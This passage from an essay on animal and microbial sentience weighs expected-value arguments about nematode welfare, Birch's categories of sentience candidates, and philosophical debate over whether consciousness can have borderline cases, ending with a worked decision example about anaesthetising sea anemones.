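Grilo is only about 59 per cent confident that the interventions he examined benefit nematodes. If nematodes enjoy their lives on balance, the same charities do enormous harm. He argues that we shouldn't ignore an effect just because we don't know whether it is good or bad. Suppose a campaign is certain to help farmed animals by 1 unit. It also has a 30 per cent chance of harming nematodes by 1,000 units, a 20 per cent chance of helping them by 1,000 units and a 50 per cent chance of not affecting them. The expected result is 1 − 300 + 200 = −99 units, so the campaign looks harmful.

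The arithmetic is correct, but the result is meaningful only if the 30 and the 20 are. Reversing them would change the result to +101. When nobody has evidence about whether a nematode has a good life, a small change in a guess decides whether a charity is among the best or the worst in the world. Joey Savoie, who runs the charity incubator Ambitious Impact, responded that estimates below a certain level of robustness don't change his mind. Grilo replied that people should also be very unsure of their earlier beliefs, and so more willing to change them. That uncertainty is a reason to hold an old view loosely, but a weak reason to adopt a new one whose direction depends on a guess.

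Another objection is that Grilo used a method for something it wasn't designed to do. Rethink Priorities estimated how much the welfare of larger animals counts, and Grilo extrapolated from those estimates to nematodes. Bob Fischer, who led the Rethink Priorities work, supports using the models only for animals whose sentience is plausible enough. Grilo asks where that threshold is. Rethink Priorities published a welfare estimate for silkworms, though it gave them a probability of sentience of 8.2 per cent, hardly more than the nematode's 6.8. Grilo reports in *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* that Fischer doesn't think the method suits silkworms either. That makes Fischer's position more consistent, but the threshold is still a matter of judgement.

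Grilo argues in the same post that the assumptions behind the published estimates imply much larger effects on microorganisms than on nematodes. Earth has roughly 10³⁰ microbes, so a microbe would need only about a two-billionth of a nematode's expected importance for microbes to matter more in total. Davis's estimates for single cells fall below that threshold if taken literally, but he warned against doing so.

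### Ignoring very small probabilities

One way to keep tiny probabilities multiplied by huge stakes from dominating a decision is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Philosophers illustrate the reason with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, yet most people think it is reasonable to refuse.

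This helps with nematodes only if the probability that they are sentient is small enough to ignore, and people disagree about whether it is. Rethink Priorities' *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* points out that the probabilities for shrimp and insects are relatively low but not extremely low, so they don't fall into the stranger's category. Grilo says the same of nematodes. He notes that people find it reasonable to fasten their seat belts on short trips, even though the risk of dying in a car is around three in a billion per kilometre. But fastening a seat belt takes almost no effort, and there is good evidence that it works. The person who built the model that gave 6.8 per cent thinks the true figure is so much closer to zero that acting on it would be giving in to a mugging. Anna could hardly say that of her 2 per cent, because a risk of one in fifty isn't negligible, even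 if people sometimes choose to ignore it.

### Accepting the uncomfortable conclusion

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, takes the argument further than most. In *Moral Circle Explosion* (2022), he argues that we should give at least some moral consideration to quintillions of beings, including invertebrates and some AI systems, because we can't rule out that they matter and we can now affect them across the world and for generations to come.

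If total welfare is what matters, the hardest consequence to accept is that enough slightly happy insects are better than billions of happy people. Sebo named this consequence in the title of *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (2023), a pun on the philosopher Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Sebo is willing to accept the consequence, though many people would see it as a reason to reject the theory.

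In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) suppose that concern for a being should be proportional to its capacity for good and bad feelings, and that an insect has at least a millionth of a person's capacity. With about 10¹⁹ insects alive, their combined interests would then outweigh ours more than a thousand times over. They observe that Sebo's book *The Moral Circle*, like Birch's, comes close to such conclusions but recommends fairly moderate steps for the near future. They don't say whether we should give human interests lower priority or abandon the principles that seem to require it.

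A person can reject the conclusion without being certain that worms feel nothing, either by denying that small amounts of welfare add up without limit or by holding that we have special duties to other people. These are ethical views, and someone with Ben's 40 per cent estimate can hold them as consistently as Anna can.

### Birch's candidates and priorities

Birch avoids the multiplication in *The Edge of Sentience* by using categories instead of probabilities. He uses "sentience" narrowly, to mean the capacity for good or bad feelings. A *sentience candidate* must have a realistic possibility of being sentient, and the evidence must be rich enough for people to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. An *investigation priority* does not meet this standard, but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for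 precautions.

| Organism | Birch's category |
|---|---|
| All adult vertebrates; octopuses and their close relatives; crabs, lobsters and most of their relatives; adult insects | Sentience candidates |
| Nematodes, snails and slugs, spiders, insect larvae, some shrimps | Investigation priorities |
| Plants, single cells | Neither |

Jellyfish and sea anemones are not on his list of invertebrates. They seem to have a reasonable claim to be investigation priorities, since people catch jellyfish for food and the most important tests, such as learning across a gap in time, have not yet been done.

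Birch doubts that the nematode meets any of the LSE's markers of sentience apart from nociception, but he would accept it as a candidate if it met many of them.

Birch places plants lower, regardless of their intelligence, because much of their impressive behaviour consists of flexible growth. Animal embryos also grow flexibly, long before they have a nervous system. Nobody takes that as evidence that a non-neural kind of sentience guides the embryo, and Birch thinks the same standard should apply to plants. He invites plant researchers to produce results like those for octopuses, which avoid a chamber where they were in apparent pain and come to prefer one where they received a local anaesthetic.

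For single cells, Birch objects mainly to the quality of the evidence that Reber and Baluška cite. For decision-making, they cite only a magazine article whose author playfully credited *E. coli* with free will. For learning to avoid harm, they rely on Jennings's old observations of *Stentor*, which Birch says need replicating to modern standards. The 2019 replication confirmed the order of the cell's reactions, but this doesn't show that the cell learns. The newer claims of conditioning in *Stentor* probably wouldn't change Birch's view much either. He points out that single neurons taken from a sea slug can show the simplest kind of learning from reward, and concludes that such learning is not evidence of sentience.

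For sentience candidates, Birch wants citizens' panels to debate which precautions are proportionate to the risk. They would ask whether a measure is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent with how we treat other cases. For investigation priorities, he proposes that companies wanting to farm them should need a licence and, where necessary, pay for the research behind a code of good practice. That could affect firms that breed nematodes to kill garden pests. It would not protect nematodes in ploughed fields, and Birch expects that no panel would find a ban on pesticides or driving reasonably necessary even to protect insects, which have a stronger claim than nematodes.

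Grilo would object that this ignores most of the animals that might be suffering. The framework is open about this omission, and requires only that people avoid causing *gratuitous* suffering, not that they maximise the welfare of everything that might be sentient. It also makes agreement easier, since Anna and Ben could both support more research on nematodes without settling whether the probability that nematodes are sentient is 2 or 40 per cent.

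Anna and Ben might still disagree about the boundary. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong question why Birch dismisses sentience in plants and bacteria as speculative but takes seriously the theory that the midbrain is enough for experience, which many researchers also consider speculative. Birch describes including all adult insects as a judgement call that another panel of experts could easily make differently. His best defence on plants is that advocates of midbrain theories can at least point to evidence from mammals. That difference is real, but it only shows that plants have less in common with the animals we are sure about. Birch also doesn't say how probable a "realistic possibility" has to be, so Anna and Ben would each have to decide whether 2 per cent is enough.

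## Vagueness or ignorance: what kind of doubt these cases present

Birch's line between nematodes and plants marks where he thinks further research is a priority, not where sentience begins. Anyone trying to find where it begins would first want to rank the organisms. The table compares seven of them on four features, using the experiments already described.

| Organism | Neurons | Centralisation | Associative learning | Trade-offs |
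|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | None | A single cell | No convincing evidence | A crude one, between food and repellents |
| *Stentor* | None | A single cell | One claim, without an unpaired control | Not shown |
| Pea plant | None | No centre | One positive result and a failed repeat | Not shown |
| Starlet sea anemone | A nerve net | No centre | Yes, in one laboratory | Not shown |
| Box jellyfish | About 4,000 in its rhopalia | Four centres | Yes, in one laboratory | Not shown |
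| Nematode | 302 | One main centre, at the throat | Yes, in many laboratories | Yes |
| Bee | Roughly a million | A brain | Yes, including complex kinds | Yes |

The bee is easy to rank above the pea because it does well in every column and the pea does well in none. The order of the organisms in between depends on the column. The box jellyfish has about 13 times as many neurons as the nematode, but it divides them among four centres, and nobody has shown it balancing a harm against a reward. A bacterium has no neurons, yet it makes a crude trade-off because food and repellents both affect how often it tumbles.

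Some of the gaps may exist only because nobody has done the experiment. But even if box jellyfish do make trade-offs, they would still have more neurons than the nematode and be less centralised. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, warns against treating evolution as a ladder, because it branches, though he asks whether a few especially important inventions might still have a natural order. Even if they do, we would still need to know which invention matters for sentience. A boundary based on neurons would separate the pea from the anemone, one based on centralisation would fall somewhere among the animals, and one based on trade-offs would put the bacterium on the same side as the bee.

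### The argument from small steps

Reber asked how the first sentient birds could have had parents that felt nothing, and concluded that sentience must go back to the first cells. A gradualist denies that there had to be a first sentient bird, or a first sentient animal of any kind. The argument runs:

1. Sentience depends on physical features, such as how widely a nervous system shares its signals.
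2. These features evolved in small steps, with hardly any difference between parents and offspring.
3. No single step seems important enough to turn an animal that feels nothing into one that feels something.
4. So there were probably animals in between, of which it was neither definitely true nor definitely false that they felt anything.

This argument is about ancestors, so it doesn't show that any species alive today is borderline. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, observes that no living animal has half a nervous system, although nervous systems almost certainly evolved slowly. The in-between animals may all be extinct. However, every bee develops from a single cell in small steps, so if bees are sentient and their eggs are not, the same argument applies to bee embryos.

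Most of the dispute is about step 3. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, defends it by considering what a sharp start to feeling would look like. It might resemble water freezing, where a small drop in temperature makes a large difference. But many properties of water change together when it freezes, and we see no such jump when we compare animals or follow a fetus as it develops. If feeling started suddenly while everything else changed slowly, its start would make almost no difference to what an animal does. Freezing also takes time, so even this model allows a brief period in between.

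Alternatively, the first feeling might have been so slight that nobody should expect to notice its effects. Schwitzgebel compares this to owning a single penny, which is only slightly, but still definitely, different from owning nothing. He objects that it is hard to find an animal with so little experience. A lizard sees in detail, so if it is conscious at all, it presumably has detailed visual experiences. Ants and snails also sense too much for any experience they have to be that slight. Finding something simple enough means considering systems closer to Chalmers's thermostat.

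This objection is weaker than the first. It assumes that an animal's experiences are about as rich as its senses, but people process a good deal of what they see without experiencing it. A snail might detect many things and feel only a bare urge to withdraw. Such minimal experience therefore remains possible, although we have no evidence for it, only a wish to avoid borderline cases.

Many theories of consciousness, such as global workspace theory, seem to leave room for borderline cases. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel points out that a system could make a signal available to only some of its parts, and he sees no reason to expect an exact number of parts at which consciousness begins. He doesn't claim to know which animals are borderline, because that depends on which theory is true. They might be garden snails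 if consciousness requires learning as flexible as a bee's, or jellyfish if it requires much less.

### How experience might have begun gradually

Godfrey-Smith describes one way it could have happened. All living cells sense their surroundings and respond in ways that serve them, which gives them a very minimal point of view. Nervous systems then recreated these abilities on the scale of a whole body. The polyp *Hydra* has four separate nerve nets with different jobs, and they produce their own rhythms without needing a stimulus. Neural activity may be more integrated in swimming jellyfish. In worms, insects and vertebrates, patterns of activity extend across much of the brain, and sensory input can alter them at many points. Even *C. elegans* uses part of its small nervous system to account for how its own movements affect its senses.

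On this account, neural activity became more like experience as these features came together. Godfrey-Smith presents much of the account as a story about how experience could have arisen, and accepts that some of his guesses about early nervous systems may be wrong. The combination makes experience seem less mysterious to him, but he gives little weight to that impression. A critic can still ask why a pattern of activity across the brain should feel like anything.

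Gradualism doesn't commit him to sentient plants or bacteria. He notes that height can come in degrees without many more people being tall than we thought. A gradualist could also believe that experience began recently, perhaps only in mammals, and developed slowly there. He doesn't think that an organism's features add up to a degree of sentience, such as 0.2 or 0.6. Biologists can describe organisms as more or less complex in their anatomy, genes or life cycle without ranking them all by overall complexity, and he thinks experience is similar.

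The philosopher David Papineau instead locates the vagueness in our concept of consciousness. In a healthy person, several physical properties normally occur together: a kind of brain activity, the job it does, and perhaps the brain's representation of its own state. Papineau argues that our concept doesn't pick out just one of these. Schwitzgebel quotes his comparison with a word for whale oil in a community that has never seen any other kind. Traders then bring in a petroleum product that looks and works the same. The product counts as whale oil if the word stands for anything with that look and use, but not if it stands for a particular substance. Nothing in how people have used the word so far decides between these meanings.

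If Papineau is right, a perfect emulation of a nematode could be a borderline case without being halfway along any scale, because it would do everything the worm's neurons do but have no neurons. A plant that processed information just as an animal does would raise the same problem. Schwitzgebel is doubtful, because he thinks "conscious" refers to one obvious property that all our experiences share. The philosopher Michael Antony concludes in *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) that Papineau's argument fails.

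### Faint experience is not borderline experience

A creature with faint or simple experiences is definitely sentient. Someone coming round from an anaesthetic may be aware of very little, but *The Negative Semantic Argument* maintains that being half awake is definitely like something. Ginsburg and Jablonka speculate that jellyfish might feel only a kind of meaningless white noise. Godfrey-Smith suggests that simple animals might have a wash of experience in which they cannot tell colours, shapes and their own bodies apart. If either suggestion is right, the animals it describes are clearly sentient in the broad sense.

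Opponents of gradualism say that all its supposed borderline cases of sentience are really cases of faint sentience. In a passage that Godfrey-Smith quotes, Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen compare having a point of view to being a member of the United Nations. A country can be a more or less active member, but it either belongs or it doesn't. Godfrey-Smith finds this example surprising, because he thinks a point of view can easily be more or less well defined.

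The claim that pain can have borderline cases is less controversial. Jonathan Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017), argues that it is never vague whether a creature is conscious, but he allows that it can be vague whether a sensation is a pain or a tickle. So it might be definite that a nematode at the fructose ring feels something, but vague whether the feeling is unpleasant. Sentience in the narrow sense of good and bad feelings could then have borderline cases even if sentience in the broad sense had none.

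### The case for a sharp boundary

Many people find a borderline experience impossible to conceive. They can imagine a snail feeling something, and they can suppose that it feels nothing, but anything they imagine in between turns out to be a dim feeling, which is still a feeling. Schwitzgebel replies that to imagine a state is to imagine it as definitely like something, so the attempt would fail even if borderline states were common. A review of Michael Tye's book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* suggests that the conviction may come from a mistaken picture of the mind as some extra, non-physical stuff. Nineteenth-century believers in a vital force would have denied that anything could be borderline alive, whereas many biologists now describe viruses that way. These replies show that our failure to imagine borderline experiences is poor evidence against them, but they aren't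 evidence that any exist.

In *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008), Antony turns the intuition into an argument about concepts. He sets out four conditions for conceiving of a borderline case of anything, and argues that the concept of a conscious state fails some of them. We can conceive of borderline baldness by picturing a row of men, each with slightly less hair than the last. Antony finds nothing whose gradual change would let us picture a borderline case of consciousness in the same way. Neurons don't qualify, because our ordinary concept of consciousness leaves open whether it depends on neurons.

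In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), Antony argues that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp and correct, then familiar theories that tie consciousness to complex physical or functional properties are false. But the concept may be incorrect. Schwitzgebel suggests that people in 1500 might have thought that lead shaded gradually into gold and that life was all or nothing. They would have been wrong about both, but could still have used the words "gold" and "alive" to talk about real things.

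Simon starts from the premise that whenever something is a borderline case, some description of it will show a competent speaker why. For example, a man's height of five feet ten shows why he is a borderline case of "tall" among ordinary European men. Simon also claims that philosophical zombies, creatures physically just like us that feel nothing, are conceivable. If they are, no physical description of a jellyfish can show that it is borderline conscious, because we could accept the whole description and still coherently suppose that the jellyfish definitely feels nothing. He argues that descriptions in terms of experience also fail, for instance because they assert that a case is borderline without showing why. He concludes that there are no borderline cases of consciousness.

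One worry is that the same gap would stop a physical description from showing that a jellyfish is *definitely* conscious, and nobody would infer from this that no animal is. Simon can answer that vagueness is special because it partly consists in how speakers ought to use their words. Anyone who thinks borderline cases can exist in nature even if competent speakers can't recognise them will reject that answer. The argument also gives people who think zombies are inconceivable no reason to deny that consciousness has borderline cases.

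Tye once accepted that consciousness was vague, as Schwitzgebel recalls in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021). Tye's 2021 book presents a paradox: if consciousness is physical, it must have borderline cases, but Tye thinks such cases make no sense. He responds by distinguishing consciousness from what he calls consciousness*, which belongs to every fundamental particle. On this view, there is something it is like to be an electron, but nothing in particular. Consciousness* has no borderline cases because every particle has it.

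On Tye's view, the states of a whole animal acquire consciousness* when its particles form states that represent the world and are ready to guide action and deliberation. Each state's particular character, such as the look of something red, comes from what it represents. A tree has no such states, so for Tye its particles are conscious* but the tree is not sentient.

Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget, in their review *Michael Tye, Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, object that the problem of vagueness returns when the particles form a larger whole. For example, it may be vague whether a nematode's response to concentrated sugar represents a danger or is merely a reaction to a chemical. If it is vague whether the worm's particles have the right arrangement, it should also be vague whether the worm as a whole has consciousness*, even if it is not vague whether the particles have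 it.

### From sharpness to panpsychism, or to a hidden boundary

The philosopher Philip Goff argues for panpsychism from the claim that consciousness cannot be vague. He addresses dualists, who hold that experience is something over and above the physical, and usually also that we grasp the nature of consciousness directly, by having it. Goff combines this with the view that vagueness comes only from language, when people have not settled exactly what a word means. If we already grasp exactly what consciousness is, there is nothing left to settle, so it can never be vague whether something is conscious. If a person's particles were removed one at a time and consciousness disappeared at some stage, the removal of a single particle would therefore have to make the difference. Goff argues that a law of nature specifying this particle would be absurdly arbitrary, and that it is simpler to suppose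 that consciousness never disappears and even single particles have it.

The argument depends on premises that many people reject, especially the premise that having an experience reveals its whole nature. It also leaves the original question about whole organisms mostly unanswered. Schwitzgebel asks panpsychists whether every pair of electrons is a conscious subject, however far apart they are. A panpsychist who says yes must accept that every arbitrary collection of particles in the universe is a subject too. Otherwise, they must explain which collections count and choose again between a sharp line and borderline cases, so an anemone's status could be just as unclear as before.

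An epistemicist can accept that evolution was gradual, hold that every case has an answer, and still avoid panpsychism. On this view, "sentient" has a hidden but exact boundary, as "bald" does, so there was a first sentient animal, whose parents were almost exactly like it but felt nothing. Small steps are compatible with an exact boundary, just as a car can accelerate smoothly and still pass the speed limit at a definite moment. The gradualist's step 3 shows only that we can't see why the boundary should be in one place rather than another.

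Epistemicists usually say we don't know where a word's boundary lies because it depends on countless details of how people use the word. This explanation works fairly well for "bald" but causes trouble for "sentient". If usage fixes the boundary, the animals on either side of it hardly differ, and it would be strange if which side an animal fell on mattered a great deal morally. If the boundary is instead where feeling actually begins, something in nature must fix it. Schwitzgebel therefore suggests that epistemicists should still ask whether "conscious" is more like "green" or more like "in the lowest energy state", which an electron in a hydrogen atom either is or isn't.

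Mendelovici and Bourget show how a theory of consciousness could supply an exact boundary in nature. Francis Crick and Christof Koch once linked consciousness to neurons oscillating at roughly 40 cycles a second, and "roughly 40" could be replaced with a range of 39.12409825 to 40.185282624. So believing that consciousness is physical doesn't strictly commit anyone to borderline cases. But it is hard to see why a change in the eighth decimal place should make the difference between feeling something and feeling nothing. Mendelovici and Bourget count this mismatch as an additional drawback of such theories. The mismatch would be smaller if the first feeling were very faint, though the change would still be from no feeling to some feeling.

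### Which doubt applies to which organism

If we knew all the physical facts about an organism, we would know how it works, but not what sentience requires. To identify a borderline case, we would also need the correct theory of sentience, and would have to find that there was still no definite answer. The table shows how we might classify the seven organisms under several theories if we knew all the physical facts about them.

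| If sentience requires | Clear cases | Possible borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| Being alive | All seven are sentient | None of the seven, though viruses might be |
| A brain with detailed maps of the body and the world | The bee is sentient; the cells, pea and anemone are not | Perhaps the box jellyfish and nematode, if "detailed" is vague |
| Wide broadcasting of signals | Depends on how much is enough | Anemone, box jellyfish, nematode, perhaps the pea and the bee |
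| Any integrated information at all (Φ above zero) | All seven, one way or the other | None |

On most of these theories, a bacterium or a *Stentor* is either clearly sentient or clearly not, but the answer depends on the theory, so our doubt is mainly ignorance of which theory is true. A complete account of *Stentor*'s proteins would explain how it habituates but would not settle whether being alive is enough for feeling. A gradualist might be less willing to call these clear cases. Godfrey-Smith thinks cells have some of the features that make up experience in us, though he does not count them as sentient.

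We also don't know whether the pea can learn by association, though better experiments could settle this. The result wouldn't matter on a theory that requires neurons, or on biopsychism, which counts the pea as sentient even if it learns nothing. Vagueness matters more for plants if sentience depends on broadcasting, because it may be vague whether a calcium wave counts as broadcasting. It also matters more if Papineau is right that our concept of sentience leaves open whether it refers to what neurons do or what they are.

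The anemone is a better candidate for a borderline case. Even with a complete map of its nerve net, we might be unsure whether its signals were integrated, or whether the anemone was one subject. Under integrated information theory, both questions have exact answers. But Φ is extremely hard to calculate for a real nervous system, so in practice our doubt under this theory would be ignorance of those answers rather than vagueness.

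Much of the doubt about the box jellyfish is still ordinary ignorance. No one has tested it for trace conditioning or for memory shared between rhopalia, and the results might move it closer to a clear case. But if the rhopalia turned out to share some memories and not others, we would know more about the animal and still not know whether that was enough for sentience.

Researchers know the nematode's wiring unusually well, which makes the two kinds of doubt easier to separate. Suppose they confirm that a worm in a T-maze detects which side it is lying on and corrects its turn. We could then trace every signal involved and still wonder whether this amounts to a model of the body or merely a switch that reverses a bend. Studying more worms would not remove that doubt, but a better theory of what a model must do to produce experience might. Such a theory might also show that the requirement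 comes in degrees, which would make the nematode a borderline case.

The bee is probably a clear case on more theories than the nematode is. It is sentient on Klein and Barron's theory and not sentient on a theory that requires a mammalian cortex, so doubt about whether bees are sentient is mostly doubt about which theory is right. Vagueness seems most likely in the middle of the table, among the nerve nets and the smallest brains, although that would change if sentience required something found only in mammals.

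### A decision with three possibilities

Suppose a laboratory cuts up sea anemones to study how they regrow, and is deciding whether to anaesthetise them first. The anaesthetic costs 20 units in time and money. If anemones are definitely sentient, it prevents 100 units of suffering, and if they definitely aren't, it prevents none. The researchers give these probabilities, which are invented:

- definitely sentient: 10 per cent
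- borderline: 30 per cent
- definitely not sentient: 60 per cent

If a form asks only for the probability that anemones are sentient, researchers who agree about anemones can still give different answers, because they have to decide how to count the 30 per cent chance that anemones are a borderline case. One researcher counts only the definite cases and writes "10 per cent", so the expected benefit is 10 units and the anaesthetic isn't worth using. Another counts the borderline cases as well and writes "40 per cent", so the expected benefit is 40 units and the anaesthetic is worth using.

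With a third option, they can discuss what they actually disagree about, which is how much a borderline case should count.

| Weight given to a borderline case | Expected benefit | Worth a cost of 20? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | No |
| A quarter | 10 + 7.5 = 17.5 | No |
| Half | 10 + 15 = 25 | Yes |
| Full | 10 + 30 = 40 | Yes |

The decision changes at a weight of one third. No experiment on anemones could determine the right weight, since it depends on how we should treat a creature that neither definitely suffers nor definitely doesn't. Simon notes that whether a being can have borderline moral status probably depends on whether it can be borderline conscious. The researchers might also refuse to choose a weight, arguing that there is no definite fact about how much good the anaesthetic would do. They could then say only that the expected benefit is between 10 and 40 units, which doesn't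 settle what to do.

Giving a borderline case half weight differs from giving it a 50 per cent chance of being sentient. If the anemones had a 50 per cent chance of being sentient, the anaesthetic would prevent either 100 units of suffering or none, whereas if they are borderline, neither is definitely true. An epistemicist would reject the borderline option and divide its 30 per cent between sentient and not sentient. An equal split gives an expected benefit of 25 units, the same as half weight, so the two views can recommend the same action for different reasons.

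The third option also affects whether it makes sense to wait for more research. Even a perfect study would have a 30 per cent chance of finding that the question has no yes-or-no answer, so the laboratory should decide beforehand what it would do in that case. Birch's precautions apply to animals with a realistic possibility of being sentient, but if we knew that anemones were borderline, we would know that they were not definitely sentient. A law based on his rule would also need to say whether it covered borderline animals.
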